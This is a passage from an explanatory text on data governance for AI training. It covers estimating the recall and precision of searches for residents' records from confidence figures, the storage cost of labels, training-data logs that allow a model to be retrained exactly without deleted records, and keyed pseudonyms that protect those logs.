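With reliable confidence figures, the company can also estimate a search's recall and precision before running it. Suppose 1 million records each have a 90 percent chance of concerning a resident and another 2 million each have a 30 percent chance. Together they should contain about 1.5 million residents' records. Taking only the first group would find about 900,000 of them, for a recall of 60 percent and a precision of 90 percent. Residents among the "unknown" records would lower the true recall, so the company would still need to check a sample of those.

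Storage is hardly an obstacle. At 20 bytes each, labels for 100 million records take 2 gigabytes. The developer also needs a log of which records each model was trained on. In *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), the researcher Abdullah X kept such a log while further training a model with 2.8 billion weights. The log was less than 0.04 percent of the size of one saved copy of the model and its training state. Using it, he repeated the run without a random 5 percent of the records and reproduced his reference run exactly, though the repeat took almost as long as the original.

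He warns that the identifiers in such a log can be sensitive even after the company deletes the records. He suggests replacing the identifiers with codes that only someone with a secret key can link to the originals. A developer could protect territory labels in the same way, store them apart from the training data, and delete them once it has retired every model trained on the labeled records.
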